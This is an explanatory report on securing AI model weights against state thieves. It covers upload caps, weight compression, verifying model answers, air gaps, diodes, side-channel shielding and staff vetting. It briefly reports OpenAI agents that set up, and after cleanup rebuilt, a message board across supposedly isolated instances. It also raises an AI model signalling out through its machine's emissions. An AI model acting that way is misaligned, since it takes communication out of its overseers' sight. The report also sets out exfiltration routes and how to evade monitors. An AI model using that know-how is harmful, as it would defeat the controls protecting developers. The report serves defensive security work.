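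The traditional obstacle to formal proof is the amount of work it takes. The developers of seL4, the core of a secure operating system, wrote about 165,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, and adding a single feature later took about a person-year of further proof work. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, thinks AI may remove much of this work. Donaldson worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years, then turned to random testing because it found real faults in very large programs. AI models have since become good at writing proofs, which needn't be taken on trust because a conventional program checks them. A mistake wastes time, but the checker should reject the faulty proof.

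AI has already greatly reduced the time needed to build a verified system in at least one case. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one specialist used ordinary consumer AI subscriptions to build such a system in five weeks, from the application down to a finished chip design. Earlier systems of this type took expert teams years. The specialist does not claim that others could repeat this. In Galois' *High Voltage* project, two companies are trying to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, a widely used program for encrypted connections. RAND's AI security center conceived and funded the project. The companies hope to finish in days or weeks and will document the obstacles if they fail.

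Researchers had already analyzed WireGuard's method for setting up a connection. But Robben and Vanhoef point out in *Security Testing of WireGuard Implementations* that a user's security also depends on whether programmers have implemented that method correctly. Even where programmers have verified some of the code, users still rely on the rest. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) found 13 vulnerabilities that had escaped verification in two cryptographic libraries, nine of them in code outside the proofs. One caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

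If proofs took less work, engineers could verify more of this code, but they would still have to write the right specification. Donaldson warns that a proof checker cannot detect a mistake in the specification, and recommends testing specifications as well as reviewing them. Even a correct proof that Nvidia's network card accepts commands only from the server's administrator would not help a cloud company whose customers are the administrators. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) adds that the model used in a proof may misrepresent the hardware or older software around the verified code.

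The checking tools can be wrong too. Donaldson's team used random testing to find errors in commercial tools that chip designers rely on to approve their designs, including cases where a tool accepted a false claim. Donaldson is not sure how dangerous such errors are in practice.

Donaldson is now working on Keystone, a project that aims to produce verified software for running language models. This is a promising target because the correct output has an exact mathematical definition, based on the model's weights and the preceding text. But a proof that the software computes this output correctly would not by itself show that the weights stay secret. Someone would have to define secrecy as a separate property and decide which kinds of leak it covers.

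RAND recommends building prototypes even though its inference site relies on formal proofs. As proofs become easier to produce, engineers can spend less of their testing time on individual programs and more on hardware, settings and the connections between parts.

### What a test cannot settle

According to *AI Security Priorities*, commercial red teams can often imitate criminals and some routine state operations, but none can fully simulate a state's top-priority operation. (Several of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming.) The paper suggests partly making up for this by giving the team things a state might obtain, such as an employee's password, entry to the building, full knowledge of the design, or the network access that a secret software flaw would provide. The exercise then shows how far an attacker could get with that help. Government teams could also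 draw on intelligence about real attackers.

If a weak team can break into a system, a state could too, so even a modest test can rule out a bad system. The SemiAnalysis testers, for example, used only public knowledge and still got into other customers' data. But a weak team's failure is little evidence that a state would also fail. Some measurements depend less on the tester's skill. An engineer can run a hardware limiter at maximum load and measure how much data gets through, although this will not reveal whether a supplier has secretly altered the device.

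A prototype much smaller than a gigawatt data center will reveal some problems but miss others. If the settings of two devices conflict on four machines, they will probably conflict on 40,000. But a monitoring system that works on ten servers may fail at a large site, where there are also more staff to vet and more deliveries to inspect. Engineers could reduce this problem by building one full-size enclave instead of a miniature of the whole site. They should publish the prototype's size with their results, so that nobody assumes a speed measured on 16 chips will hold at a national facility.

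Passing a test does not prove that a system is safe. Donaldson quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's observation that testing can reveal bugs but never show that there are none. A clean result may just mean that the testers were not very good, and it goes out of date when the system changes. OpenAI's agents had a new message board within four days of the cleanup. *AI Security Priorities* suggests continuous checks, citing US nuclear regulators, who station full-time inspectors at every operating reactor.

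Another objection is that security levels confuse being secure with enforcing a policy. The policy may be wrong, and no one can write rules for every method a state might use. A test that only confirms that each rule works will miss whatever the rules miss. Testers can partly avoid this problem by judging the outcome. They could put a dummy weight file in the enclave, let a red team try to get it out by any lawful route, and measure how much escapes. The team might find a route that no rule covers, though it could still overlook one that a state would use.

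None of these objections makes testing pointless. Testing would achieve little if a company ignored the results, so *AI Security Priorities* calls for repair deadlines, for example two weeks for the most urgent repairs, followed by a second test. A more serious concern is that good test results might be a poor predictor of how well a site resists a real state. Researchers could check this by comparing companies' results with the thefts they later suffer, but states are rarely caught, so there may never be enough known cases to do this for SL5.

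## Limiting how much data can leave

A cap on outgoing data is one of the few defenses whose strength anyone can calculate before building it. The weights take up terabytes, while a page of text takes up a few kilobytes. A connection just fast enough for the model's answers could therefore take years to transmit the weights, even if a thief controls every server in the enclave. Ryan Greenblatt made this argument in 2024 in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The SL5 Standard calls for such a cap but doesn't specify a number.

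### How long a theft would take

A simple formula gives the time a thief needs to send out a complete copy:

T = W / (k × B)

Here T is the time, W is the size of the weight file and B is the cap in bytes per second. The thief can shrink the file by a factor of k before sending it, so k is 1 if the thief sends it unchanged.

If a developer wants the theft of a one-terabyte model to take at least two years (about 63 million seconds), the cap with k = 1 is roughly 16 kilobytes per second (kB/s). That is about the speed of an ISDN telephone line from the 1990s.

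*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) allows two bytes per token, so this cap lets about 8,000 tokens leave per second. Citing measurements by SemiAnalysis, the paper puts the output of DeepSeek-R1, a large open model, at around 10,000 tokens per second per GPU, or less. The whole enclave could therefore send out about as much text as one GPU running DeepSeek-R1 can generate.

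A thief who can compress the file to a quarter of its size (k = 4) would finish stealing it in six months. The developer would have to lower the cap to 4 kB/s, or about 2,000 tokens per second, to make the theft take two years again.

| Shrinking factor k | Time to steal 1 TB at 16 kB/s | Cap needed for two years | Tokens per second under that cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 16 kB/s | 8,000 |
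| 4 | 6 months | 4 kB/s | 2,000 |
| 16 | 6.5 weeks | 1 kB/s | 500 |
| 100 | 1 week | 0.16 kB/s | 80 |

A longer theft gives the defender more chances to notice it. Suppose the security staff have a 0.5% chance of spotting the thief on any given day. A theft that takes two years would then have about a 3% chance of finishing unnoticed. The chance rises to about 40% if the theft takes six months, and 80% if it takes six and a half weeks. The model also loses value while the thief waits, and after months or years it may no longer be worth having (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*).

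Someone who controls the servers could bypass a software cap on them, so the limit has to be in separate equipment. Greenblatt suggests a cable connection that physically cannot carry more than a set rate, so the limit holds even if monitoring fails. Splitters in the fiber could feed several independent counters of outgoing data. The developer could order some of these from an unusual manufacturer, in case a supplier has tampered with the others. A counter this simple needs no network connection, only a display for staff to read.

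The formula covers only data that passes through the capped connection. A thief could still carry out a disk or leak data through radio signals. The cap also does little to protect small secrets. At 16 kB/s, a one-megabyte file describing the model's architecture would leave in about a minute. An intruder could also leave the weights in place and run the model on the developer's chips. Greenblatt considers this much less harmful than theft, but still a serious problem.

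### How far a thief could shrink the weights

The least certain number in the formula is k. Developers often store each weight with fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run, and this alone can reduce the file to a quarter of its original size. A thief can shrink the file further, because a stolen copy doesn't have to work until the thief has repaired it with some extra training.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* describes shrinking an open model with 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) to about a sixteenth of its size. The compressed model was then trained on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of the amount in its original training. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%.

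The results for larger models are less clear. A model with 7 billion parameters, compressed about tenfold, fell from 70.5% to 48.5% on the same test, although the researchers gave it much less repair training. For a 70-billion-parameter model, they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. The match suggests that compression of up to 160 times is possible, but they did not check whether the model would still work. They also did not test a frontier model, and a quiz score is weak evidence of whether a compressed model could still do tasks such as finding flaws in software. A cautious builder could plan for k = 16, since a state has the resources for plenty of repair training. Values of 100 or more are a reason for concern, but the researchers did not confirm them in a working model.

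W and k have to refer to the same file. The 16-fold figure is for weights stored at 16 bits each. If a one-terabyte file already uses 4 bits per weight, the same method would shrink it only about 4-fold.

The researchers also looked for ways to make theft harder or less rewarding. Extra training made one model 3% to 10% harder to compress, which would add only about 5 to 18 days to a six-month theft. Another defense regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The researchers undid this with little effort for a single layer, but rebuilding a whole model was much harder. This defense may slow a thief down, but it isn't yet known by how much.

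They were most positive about a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records the time and place of each copy. Adding it took a tenth of a second on one GPU, and it survived further training, although they didn't test deliberate attempts to remove it. A watermark does not slow the theft, but it could help a company prove that a rival's product contains its weights, or work out which server leaked them. However, a state that uses the model in secret is unlikely to let anyone inspect the file.

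### An internal enclave or a public service

A low cap may suit an enclave that only a company's own researchers use. People read about four words (five to six tokens) per second, so 8,000 tokens per second is enough for more than a thousand researchers reading continuously. Even the 500 tokens per second that a builder would allow at k = 16 is enough for about 90.

AI agents use up the cap much faster. If each agent writes 80 tokens per second, a hundred agents alone would fill the 16 kB/s connection. Code they write for experiments also counts toward the cap, because under the SL5 draft most of it would run outside the enclave. A company close to automating its own research might want thousands of agents. Unless it could reduce what each agent sends out, it would have to run fewer agents or raise the cap, which would let a thief take the weights faster.

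The enclave can send out less data by holding back intermediate reasoning, as the SL5 draft allows, or by releasing only the best of several answers. Greenblatt also suggests putting a zone for approved researchers right next to the inner data center, with one limit on data passing between the two and another on data passing between the researchers' zone and the outside world. Much research data would then never have to leave the site. But the more traffic the inner limit allows, the faster a thief could collect the weights in the researchers' zone, which has many more people and machines, and then look for a way past the outer limit.

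If staff analyze security logs outside the enclave, the logs use some of its limited outbound bandwidth. At a kilobyte per event, the logs from one of Cisco's small Atlanta clusters would take up about a tenth of a 16 kB/s connection.

A public AI service needs much more capacity. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company generated about 100 billion words a day, while a 16 kB/s cap would allow only about 500 million. Greenblatt assumes that about a tenth of OpenAI's words came from GPT-4, then its best model. GPT-4's output alone would need about 20 times the capacity the cap allows.

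Greenblatt argues that a developer might still be able to offer a public service while limiting the total data a model sends out over its lifetime. Under a common rule for efficient training, a developer trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. A company that expected its best model to generate vastly more tokens than it was trained on would do better to spend more on training. Greenblatt therefore expects the model's lifetime output to be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than its weights, and proposes compressing the answers to reduce that difference.

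One way to limit outgoing data is to compress the strong model's answers using a weaker model whose theft the company could tolerate. One copy of the weaker model runs beside the strong model in an inner data center, and another runs in an outer data center. Both copies predict each word of the strong model's answer. The inner data center sends a code that is very short for words the weaker model rated as likely and longer for unlikely ones. The outer data center uses its copy to turn the code back into text for the customer.

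In a small experiment by Fabien Roger, this kind of compression reduced answers to less than 1 bit per token, compared with 16 bits for a two-byte token. Greenblatt hopes to reach 0.1 bits, probably by also training the strong model to write more predictably. Greenblatt estimates that, at that rate, a future model with 100 terabytes of weights could write a short book for everyone on Earth while sending out only 10 terabytes.

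A smaller and busier model is much harder to protect. Rinberg and colleagues describe a one-terabyte model whose service sends out about a terabyte a day. If that traffic takes two bytes per token, compressing each token to one bit would leave about 60 gigabytes a day. A thief who could use all of this would need 16 days to take the weights, or 4 days with k = 4.

Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that the proposal would cheaply force thieves to get past the data center's physical security, and about a 60% chance that limits and compression would at least be a useful line of defense. These are rough personal estimates, and Greenblatt disclaims expertise in security. Greenblatt also notes that the biggest uncertainty, the ratio of output to model size, depends on figures that AI companies keep private.

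### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data in May 2025 as part of its AI Safety Level 3, which is separate from RAND's SL3. The limits restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights, and security systems can block traffic if the volume looks unusual. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the limits as preliminary and more experimental than the company's other new controls. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights before being noticed.

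Unlike the hard cap in the formula, these controls rely partly on detection, so a thief who stayed within the normal range of traffic might not trigger a block. Because Anthropic also sells access to the models it protects this way, its limits have to leave room for the answers sent to customers. Anthropic has not published the limits, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take.

Anthropic reported that to set limits, its staff had to find out what data was leaving and why, which also improved their ability to detect and respond to attacks. Builders elsewhere could expect the same benefit. In an enclave, they would have to examine software downloads, backups, logs and administrators' sessions as well as the model's answers. Anthropic also sees the controls as preparation for air-gapped networks, in case these become necessary.

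In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that bandwidth limits make moving multi-terabyte weights out slower and easier to notice, though it did not design these protections to stop a state that specifically targets it. Bandwidth limits were still among the ten controls that Anthropic listed in August, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary. But Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of the ten and did not identify the six. Anthropic has used outbound limits for more than a year, but the public evidence does not show how much they would delay a state.

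### Re-checking the model's answers

A public AI service has to send answers to its users, so a thief inside it would probably try to hide pieces of the weights in those answers. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, propose checking whether the model would have written each answer.

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one using random numbers determined by a starting value, the seed. Anyone who runs the same model with the same prompt and seed should get the same text, apart from differences caused by small rounding variations in the chips' arithmetic. In the researchers' experiments, rounding left the next token uncertain at only about 2% of positions. A thief who changed a token at any other position would create a visible mismatch.

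In this design, the server between the model and the customers logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server runs a trusted copy of the model on a random sample of these records. Because the answer already exists, the copy can process all of it in one pass, which is typically three to ten times as fast as writing it token by token. The verification server then scores how plausible each token is given the seed. A token with a low score counts as suspicious, and as dangerous if the model also ranked it far down its list of candidates. Security staff investigate when too many such tokens appear.

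The scores limit how much data a thief can hide, whatever technique the thief uses. The thief can hide nothing at a position where only one token would pass the check, but can hide one bit by choosing between two tokens that would both pass. Adding up these bits over a whole answer gives the most data a thief could hide in it without failing the check.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from a collection of real conversations. On the largest model, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the information in the answers, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. For the example of a one-terabyte model that sends out a terabyte a day, this limit raises the minimum time for a theft from about one day to more than 200 days.

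In the formula, this means replacing B with the part of B that the thief can use, here 0.005 × B. Shrinking the weights still helps the thief, cutting the 200 days to 50 with k = 4 and to less than two weeks with k = 16. A real thief would probably manage less than the 0.5% ceiling, so the theft would probably take longer than these figures. The 200-fold improvement, though, is relative to a thief who could fill every answer with stolen data. Customers would notice that, and Greenblatt expects that a thief could use only a small fraction of the traffic even without this kind of check.

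The protection depends on the demanding assumptions that nobody can alter the log or predict which answers the server will check, that nothing leaks through side channels such as message timing, and that the verification server stays secure. A state that has broken into the main servers may be able to break into this one too. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running it on separate hardware and software, or almost completely disconnected from the network, which is feasible because it doesn't have to keep pace with customer requests. They acknowledge that a thief might find prompts that leave more tokens uncertain than ordinary conversations do. They present the method mainly as a step from SL3 to SL4, and as a foundation for SL5.

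Checking a sample of answers after they are sent can reveal a theft in progress but cannot stop the first pieces of the weights from leaving. A company could instead hold every answer until it passes the check, but it would then have to check all its traffic and make customers wait.

Anthropic has since built a prototype with a similar purpose. In October 2026 it reported that the prototype runs on its production systems and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless fault. This work suggests that such checks can run in a commercial service. Anthropic did not report how much hidden data could still get through, so the evidence for the 0.5% result still comes from models far smaller than the ones a state would want.

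### Lessons from a limit between servers

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built their prototype to verify how a company uses its chips, not to stop theft. If governments agreed to restrict the training of new AI models, they would need a way to check that a data center was only answering queries. Servers exchange huge amounts of data during training but very little when they answer queries, so a low cap on traffic between them could block training while still letting them answer queries. A builder of a weight enclave would face some of the same practical problems as the prototype's builders.

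The cluster consisted of two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 GPUs, and a fast Ethernet link between them. A small program on each server measured that server's network traffic every 15 seconds. From the results, Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed a limit of 1 megabyte per second (MB/s), as either an alarm threshold or a hard cap.

| Work | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | About 1 to 3 GB/s on average |
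| Training that rarely synchronizes the servers | Mostly none, with bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Answering text queries | About 10 kB/s on average |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kB/s |

The data rates of text requests and training differ by a factor of around 100,000, so even crude equipment can distinguish them. Images make weights harder to protect. The cluster reached 700 kB/s with only one image request every two seconds, more than 40 times the 16 kB/s cap in the earlier example. An enclave with a cap that low might have to restrict its models to text.

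A server must load the model before it can answer anything, and loading broke the 1 MB/s limit. At that speed, a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days to load. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts, applying the limit to the total over a longer period, or sending the weights through a trusted server that checks them first. A weight enclave could avoid the problem by capping only outgoing data. Copying a model to another site is harder to allow, because a device that counts bytes cannot distinguish it from theft, and a thief would try to exploit any exception for large transfers. The SL5 draft avoids this by keeping such transfers off the network.

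The 15-second readings also hid short bursts. Training appeared on the graphs as a steady flow of about 2 GB/s, but it consisted of many brief spikes close to the link's top speed. An alarm based on the speed at each reading could miss a burst between readings. A second alarm would catch the bursts once they totaled 2 GB in an hour, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider alarms on total volume much more reliable. A hard cap does not have this weakness, because it limits traffic without relying on readings.

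Neither of their thresholds is strict enough to protect weights. A thief who stayed just under 2 GB an hour could steal a one-terabyte model in three weeks, and one who used the full 1 MB/s would need less than 12 days. With k = 4, the theft at 1 MB/s would take under three days.

The prototype's software ran on the same servers it monitored, so anyone in control of a server could have falsified the readings. It also did not cover the separate networks that administrators use to manage the servers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge both gaps, which matter more in a weight enclave, where the cap is supposed to hold even after a thief has taken over the servers. They mention another 2026 prototype, by Amodo, that limits traffic with DPUs, network cards like Nvidia's BlueField. That design is closer to what an enclave needs, as long as the server's administrator cannot control the card.

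## Isolating the network, the building and the staff

A cap on outgoing data protects the weights only if a thief can't get them out another way. To prevent that, a company needs an isolated network, a building that doesn't leak signals, and staff and suppliers it can trust. Governments have used most of these measures for decades to protect secret intelligence, but they have much less experience using them at a site full of AI chips, where researchers may want to change the software many times a day.

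### Air gaps and data diodes

Nobody can send commands over the internet to an air-gapped machine, because it has no connection, and malicious software that gets in has no easy way to send data out. An attacker needs something to carry data across the gap, such as a USB drive, an altered component, a bribed technician or a signal that passes through the wall.

The network in the SL5 draft is isolated in a weaker sense, because its links between cities depend on encryption. Isolation can also fail in ways its designers did not expect. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents set up a message board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation group METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the board that were supposedly isolated from one another.

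In a typical data diode, an optical fiber has a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other. Even a hacker who controls every computer on the receiving side cannot send anything back through the fiber, because that end has no light source. The sender gets no confirmation that a file has arrived, so it has to transmit extra data that the receiver can use to repair errors.

Route Fifty's *Security compliance and collaboration* (2020) points out that diodes do not check the data that passes through them, so malicious files can get through. Government networks therefore also use guards, which are devices that inspect each file and block those that break a set of rules.

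Both devices are well established. Bachicha, who leads work on transfers between networks at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, lists diodes among the usual methods, along with "sneakernet", in which people carry disks by hand. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has an office for such equipment. NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* describes a strategy for improving all such devices that protect classified information. According to slides from NDIA, a defense industry association, the office also runs a government testing program. Boeing's sales page, *HardwareWall cross-domain data protection*, says the company has deployed hundreds of its systems over more than 20 years.

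A builder of an AI site could therefore buy much of this equipment and use existing tests. CSIAC (2024), a US Defense Department information center, lists a government document with requirements for designing and testing diodes. Thiergart and colleagues do not cite it.

### Screening what comes in

The SL5 draft requires a company to screen everything a model might take in, including images, audio, code and configuration files. Screening the data is harder than moving it. Over a 10-gigabit connection, 60 terabytes of text would cross a diode in about 13 hours.

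Reviewing it is much harder. If the automatic screening flagged one part in 10,000 of that text as suspicious, reviewers would have 6 gigabytes, or about a billion words, to read. That would take nearly 40 people a year of full-time work. The draft allows reviewing only a sample, which is a reasonable way to estimate how often the software raises false alarms, but reviewers could easily miss a small number of poisoned documents.

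Government guards offer only limited help with this problem. A guard can check that a file has an approved format or contains no known malware, but it cannot recognize text that will later manipulate a model. Thiergart and colleagues tell companies to record which version of the screening software checked each piece of data, so that they can repeat the check when the software improves. Repeating the check is useful for data that no model has trained on yet. If a model has already trained on a poisoned file, the new check may reveal the file but will not remove its effects from the weights.

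### A bug fix in the weight enclave

Software that runs next to the weights also needs a digital signature. After testing a program, the company uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the program's exact contents. The machines in the enclave hold a matching public key, which lets them check signatures but not create them. If anyone changes one character of the program, the signature no longer matches and the machines will not run it. A signature shows that the holder of the key approved the program, not that the program is safe, so the protection depends on good testing and on keeping the key secret.

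Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding sessions in the enclave because they would bypass this check. In these sessions, researchers often write a line of code, run it immediately and use the result to decide what to write next, so each new line runs untested. A thief with a researcher's login could use such a session to copy the weights or hide them in an innocent-looking result.

This makes errors slower to fix. If a programming error stops a training run overnight, a researcher in an ordinary laboratory could open a session on the affected machine, inspect its memory, change a line of code and try again, perhaps ten times in an hour.

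In the enclave, the researcher starts with an error message, which is small enough to send out through the capped connection. Engineers often want a copy of the machine's memory too, but sending one gigabyte at 16 kilobytes per second would take 17 hours, and the copy might contain parts of the weights. The researcher instead tries to reproduce the error outside the enclave with a less sensitive model. If this works, the researcher can do most of the repair at normal speed, and only the final version needs testing and a signature.

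An error that appears only with the full model takes much longer to fix. The researcher has to add code that reports more detail, and the changed program must be tested and signed again before it can run. If the fix needs a newer version of outside software, that software also has to go through the staging area. The SL5 draft gives no times for these steps. If each round took four hours, ten attempts would take a 40-hour working week instead of one hour. The accelerators would sit idle unless the company had other signed work ready to run.

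A company could recover some of this time by keeping a full-size copy of the model outside the enclave with random numbers in place of the trained weights. The copy would reproduce many errors that depend on the model's size, and its weights would be worthless to a thief, but it would tie up expensive chips. Automated tests could speed up signing, but an attacker who learned exactly what the tests check could write code that passes them.

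AI data centers inherited much of their design from supercomputers, so NIST bases its draft analysis of these data centers on supercomputing practice. Researchers at supercomputing centers are used to delay because they commonly submit programs to a queue and wait for results. But they can usually write and run their own code without a security team approving each version. How much requiring that approval slows AI researchers down would have to be measured in a prototype.

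### Links between sites

Where the SL5 Network runs between cities, devices at each site encrypt all traffic before it leaves and decrypt it when it arrives. Thiergart and colleagues put two devices from different suppliers in a row, so that a state with a secret way into one finds only data that the other has encrypted.

The NSA already has a "Rule of Two" like this in its program for protecting classified information with commercial products. The benefit depends on the two devices having different weaknesses. The SL5 draft requires only that different companies make them, so both could contain the same encryption software or chip. A buyer would have to ask for a list of parts to rule this out.

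The second device at each end also makes the link less dependable, because traffic has to pass through four devices instead of two. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the link is down for about 35 hours a year, twice as long as with two devices. An interruption would cut researchers off from a distant enclave, but training inside the enclave could continue because enclaves do not exchange data over these links.

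When a model trains at several sites, the enclaves would exchange updates on encrypted disks. Delivering one terabyte a day averages about 12 megabytes per second, more than 700 times the 16 kB/s cap, but the sites would wait a day between deliveries. If a training run updates the model every ten seconds, each site would complete 8,640 steps before it received anything from the others, and by then their copies of the model might have drifted far apart.

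Some training methods synchronize rarely, but a day is a very long interval. The draft's speculative example is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. It may suit the arrangement better because the sites could spend much of the day generating and scoring attempts independently.

The deliveries would also be a large operation. If three sites each exchanged disks daily with a fourth, a 90-day training run would require 540 one-way deliveries. Each disk might hold an encrypted copy of the model or data closely related to it. Governments have long used couriers for secret material, but no company is publicly known to have trained a frontier model this way. Before hiring couriers, a company could run a small experiment with delayed updates to see whether the method is worth trying.

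### Rooms built for secret intelligence

An isolated network gives little protection if someone can walk in or listen through the wall. For the building, Thiergart and colleagues start from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US rules for rooms where staff handle highly sensitive intelligence. They call such an area a Red Zone. Its walls, floor and ceiling enclose it without gaps. It has no windows unless a safety code requires them, and sound from inside must not be intelligible outside. People enter through a small chamber with two locked doors, which stops anyone from following an authorized person in.

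Staff may not bring wireless devices into the researchers' rooms or the accelerator halls, and these rooms contain no cameras, microphones or video-conferencing equipment. Guards must arrive within 5 minutes of an alarm if secret material is accessible in the room, or within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers. A running rack cannot go into a locked container, so an accelerator hall would presumably need the 5-minute response.

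The SL5 draft is stricter than the usual rules about cables. Government sites put cables in hardened, alarmed pipes when the traffic inside is unencrypted. The draft requires such protection for all weight enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, even when it is encrypted. The draft is less strict about who approves the room. Under ICD 705, a government official accredits it, but the draft lets the company's own security chief or site security manager do so. A security chief who reports to the same executives as the construction team may find it hard to reject a finished building.

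Governments have built many such rooms, and US nuclear weapons laboratories run supercomputers on classified networks. A large AI hall is harder to enclose than an office because many cables, pipes and air ducts pass through its walls. Thiergart and colleagues think SL5 may need an updated ICD 705 and extra rules for AI data centers. NIST (2026) scheduled Luis Cosio of the SL5 Task Force to speak about such rules, called AI705, at its July workshop. Staff from the US defense supercomputing program and Oak Ridge National Laboratory led or chaired other sessions, so operators of large sites have begun to take part in this work. None of these operators appears to have published what its secure halls cost to build or how often security rules delay users.

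### Shielding racks that need power and cooling

Electronic equipment gives off radio waves and vibrations and causes small changes in its power supply, all of which can leak information. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study of such leaks and the defenses against them. The leak may be accidental, or an attacker may have planted software or hardware to transmit the information. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced AI model might learn to send messages by controlling its machine's emissions.

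*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects laboratory measurements of deliberate transmissions. The last column of the table converts them into the time a thief would need to transmit a one-terabyte model without shrinking it first.

| Route | Rate in the experiment | Time to leak 1 TB |
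|---|---|---|
| Vibrations through 6 cm of steel, with special hardware | 17 megabits per second | 5 days |
| Ultrasound across 6 m of air, with special hardware | 180 kilobits per second | 1.4 years |
| Radio waves from ordinary memory chips, through 15 cm of concrete | 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years |
| Changes in a processor's power use, through the power line | 1 kilobit per second | About 250 years |
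| Magnetic fields from a processor, through a metal cage | 40 bits per second | More than 6,000 years |

The radio result matters most for an ordinary site, because the attacker needs only software on the machine and a receiver behind the wall. The leak carries 100 kilobits per second, or about 12.5 kB/s, which is nearly as much as the 16 kB/s cap. If the building is unshielded, a thief could therefore take data almost twice as fast as the cap allows, even if the company enforces the cap perfectly.

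The highest possible rate of such a leak follows from a formula in information theory:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the range of frequencies the transmitter can use, and S/N is the signal's strength divided by the background noise's strength. The defender can weaken the signal with shielding or add noise. Once the signal is much weaker than the noise, weakening it another tenfold cuts the rate about tenfold. For a transmitter using a 1-gigahertz range, MIRI calculates that the signal must be less than a millionth as strong as the noise to hold the leak to 1 kilobit per second.

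The 100-decibel rack shielding in the SL5 draft has to cut radio signals to one ten-billionth of their power, from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. MIRI cites tests in which existing enclosures achieved this at 100 megahertz and above, which leaves out the lower frequencies. It also warns that such strong shielding would be harder to achieve for racks of AI chips than for other equipment, because they need large openings for air, power and optical cables.

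Power cables can leak data even when they are filtered. A filter can remove high-frequency signals, but it has to let the mains current through, and commercial TEMPEST filters typically also pass some frequencies in the kilohertz range. MIRI estimates that the 64 power cables of eight Nvidia racks could together carry between 640 kilobits and 4.3 megabits per second at those frequencies. At the higher rate, a one-terabyte model would leak in about three weeks. The proposed remedy is to add random noise to each cable and use a sensor that subtracts the known noise to find any hidden signal.

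Cooling creates a similar problem, because water and metal pipes can carry sound and electrical signals. The proposed design breaks the path by letting the water fall through air into a tank inside the enclosure. Air reaches the racks through metal meshes and ducts with two right-angled bends, which block radio waves. Data center engineers would need to know how much extra pumping and fan power each of these changes requires.

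MIRI estimates that the materials to shield eight racks would cost about $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the cost of the racks. This appears to be the only public estimate for shielding AI racks against leaks of this kind, but it is a weak basis for an SL5 budget. It comes from three weeks of desk research without a prototype, assumes large-scale production, and leaves out guards and inspections. The design is also meant to help inspectors monitor a data center whose owner might cheat on an international agreement. It assumes the owner would avoid anything likely to be detected, but a foreign intelligence service stealing weights may not care whether someone eventually notices.

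The design also allows a leak of a few kilobits per second, which may be slow enough to protect weights. At 5 kilobits per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 50 years to leak, or about three if the thief could shrink it to a sixteenth of its size. But a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about a twentieth of a second, and a thief with that key might be able to read a stolen disk. A builder could therefore use cheaper shielding around some accelerators and stronger shielding around the equipment that holds keys, as long as the less protected racks contained no keys.

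For an early test, engineers could enclose one working rack rather than a whole hall, connect its normal power and cooling, and measure the leaks at full load. They should repeat the measurements after technicians have opened the doors and replaced parts, because a year of maintenance may weaken shielding that worked when it was installed.

### Vetting staff and requiring two people

Some people must have access to the weights or to the machines that hold them. Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, with stricter requirements at higher levels. Everyone completes a detailed background form modeled on the one for US government clearance applicants.

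| Level | Additional checks and duties |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Ordinary confidentiality agreement; periodic checks for criminal records; account audits |
| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and references; notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems; limits that continue after the person leaves |

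Only people at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. The draft describes SenL-5 as a level for custodians of the weights, which suggests a small group. But it puts every room with access to the SL5 Network inside a Red Zone, including researchers' offices. A company would therefore have to give most of its researchers the highest level or have a SenL-5 employee accompany them continuously. If 300 researchers lacked SenL-5 and one escort could watch five of them, the company would need 60 escorts at a time.

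Even without researchers in the room, staffing each zone with two people around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and illness. Remote monitoring might replace one of the two at quiet times, but the draft does not provide for that.

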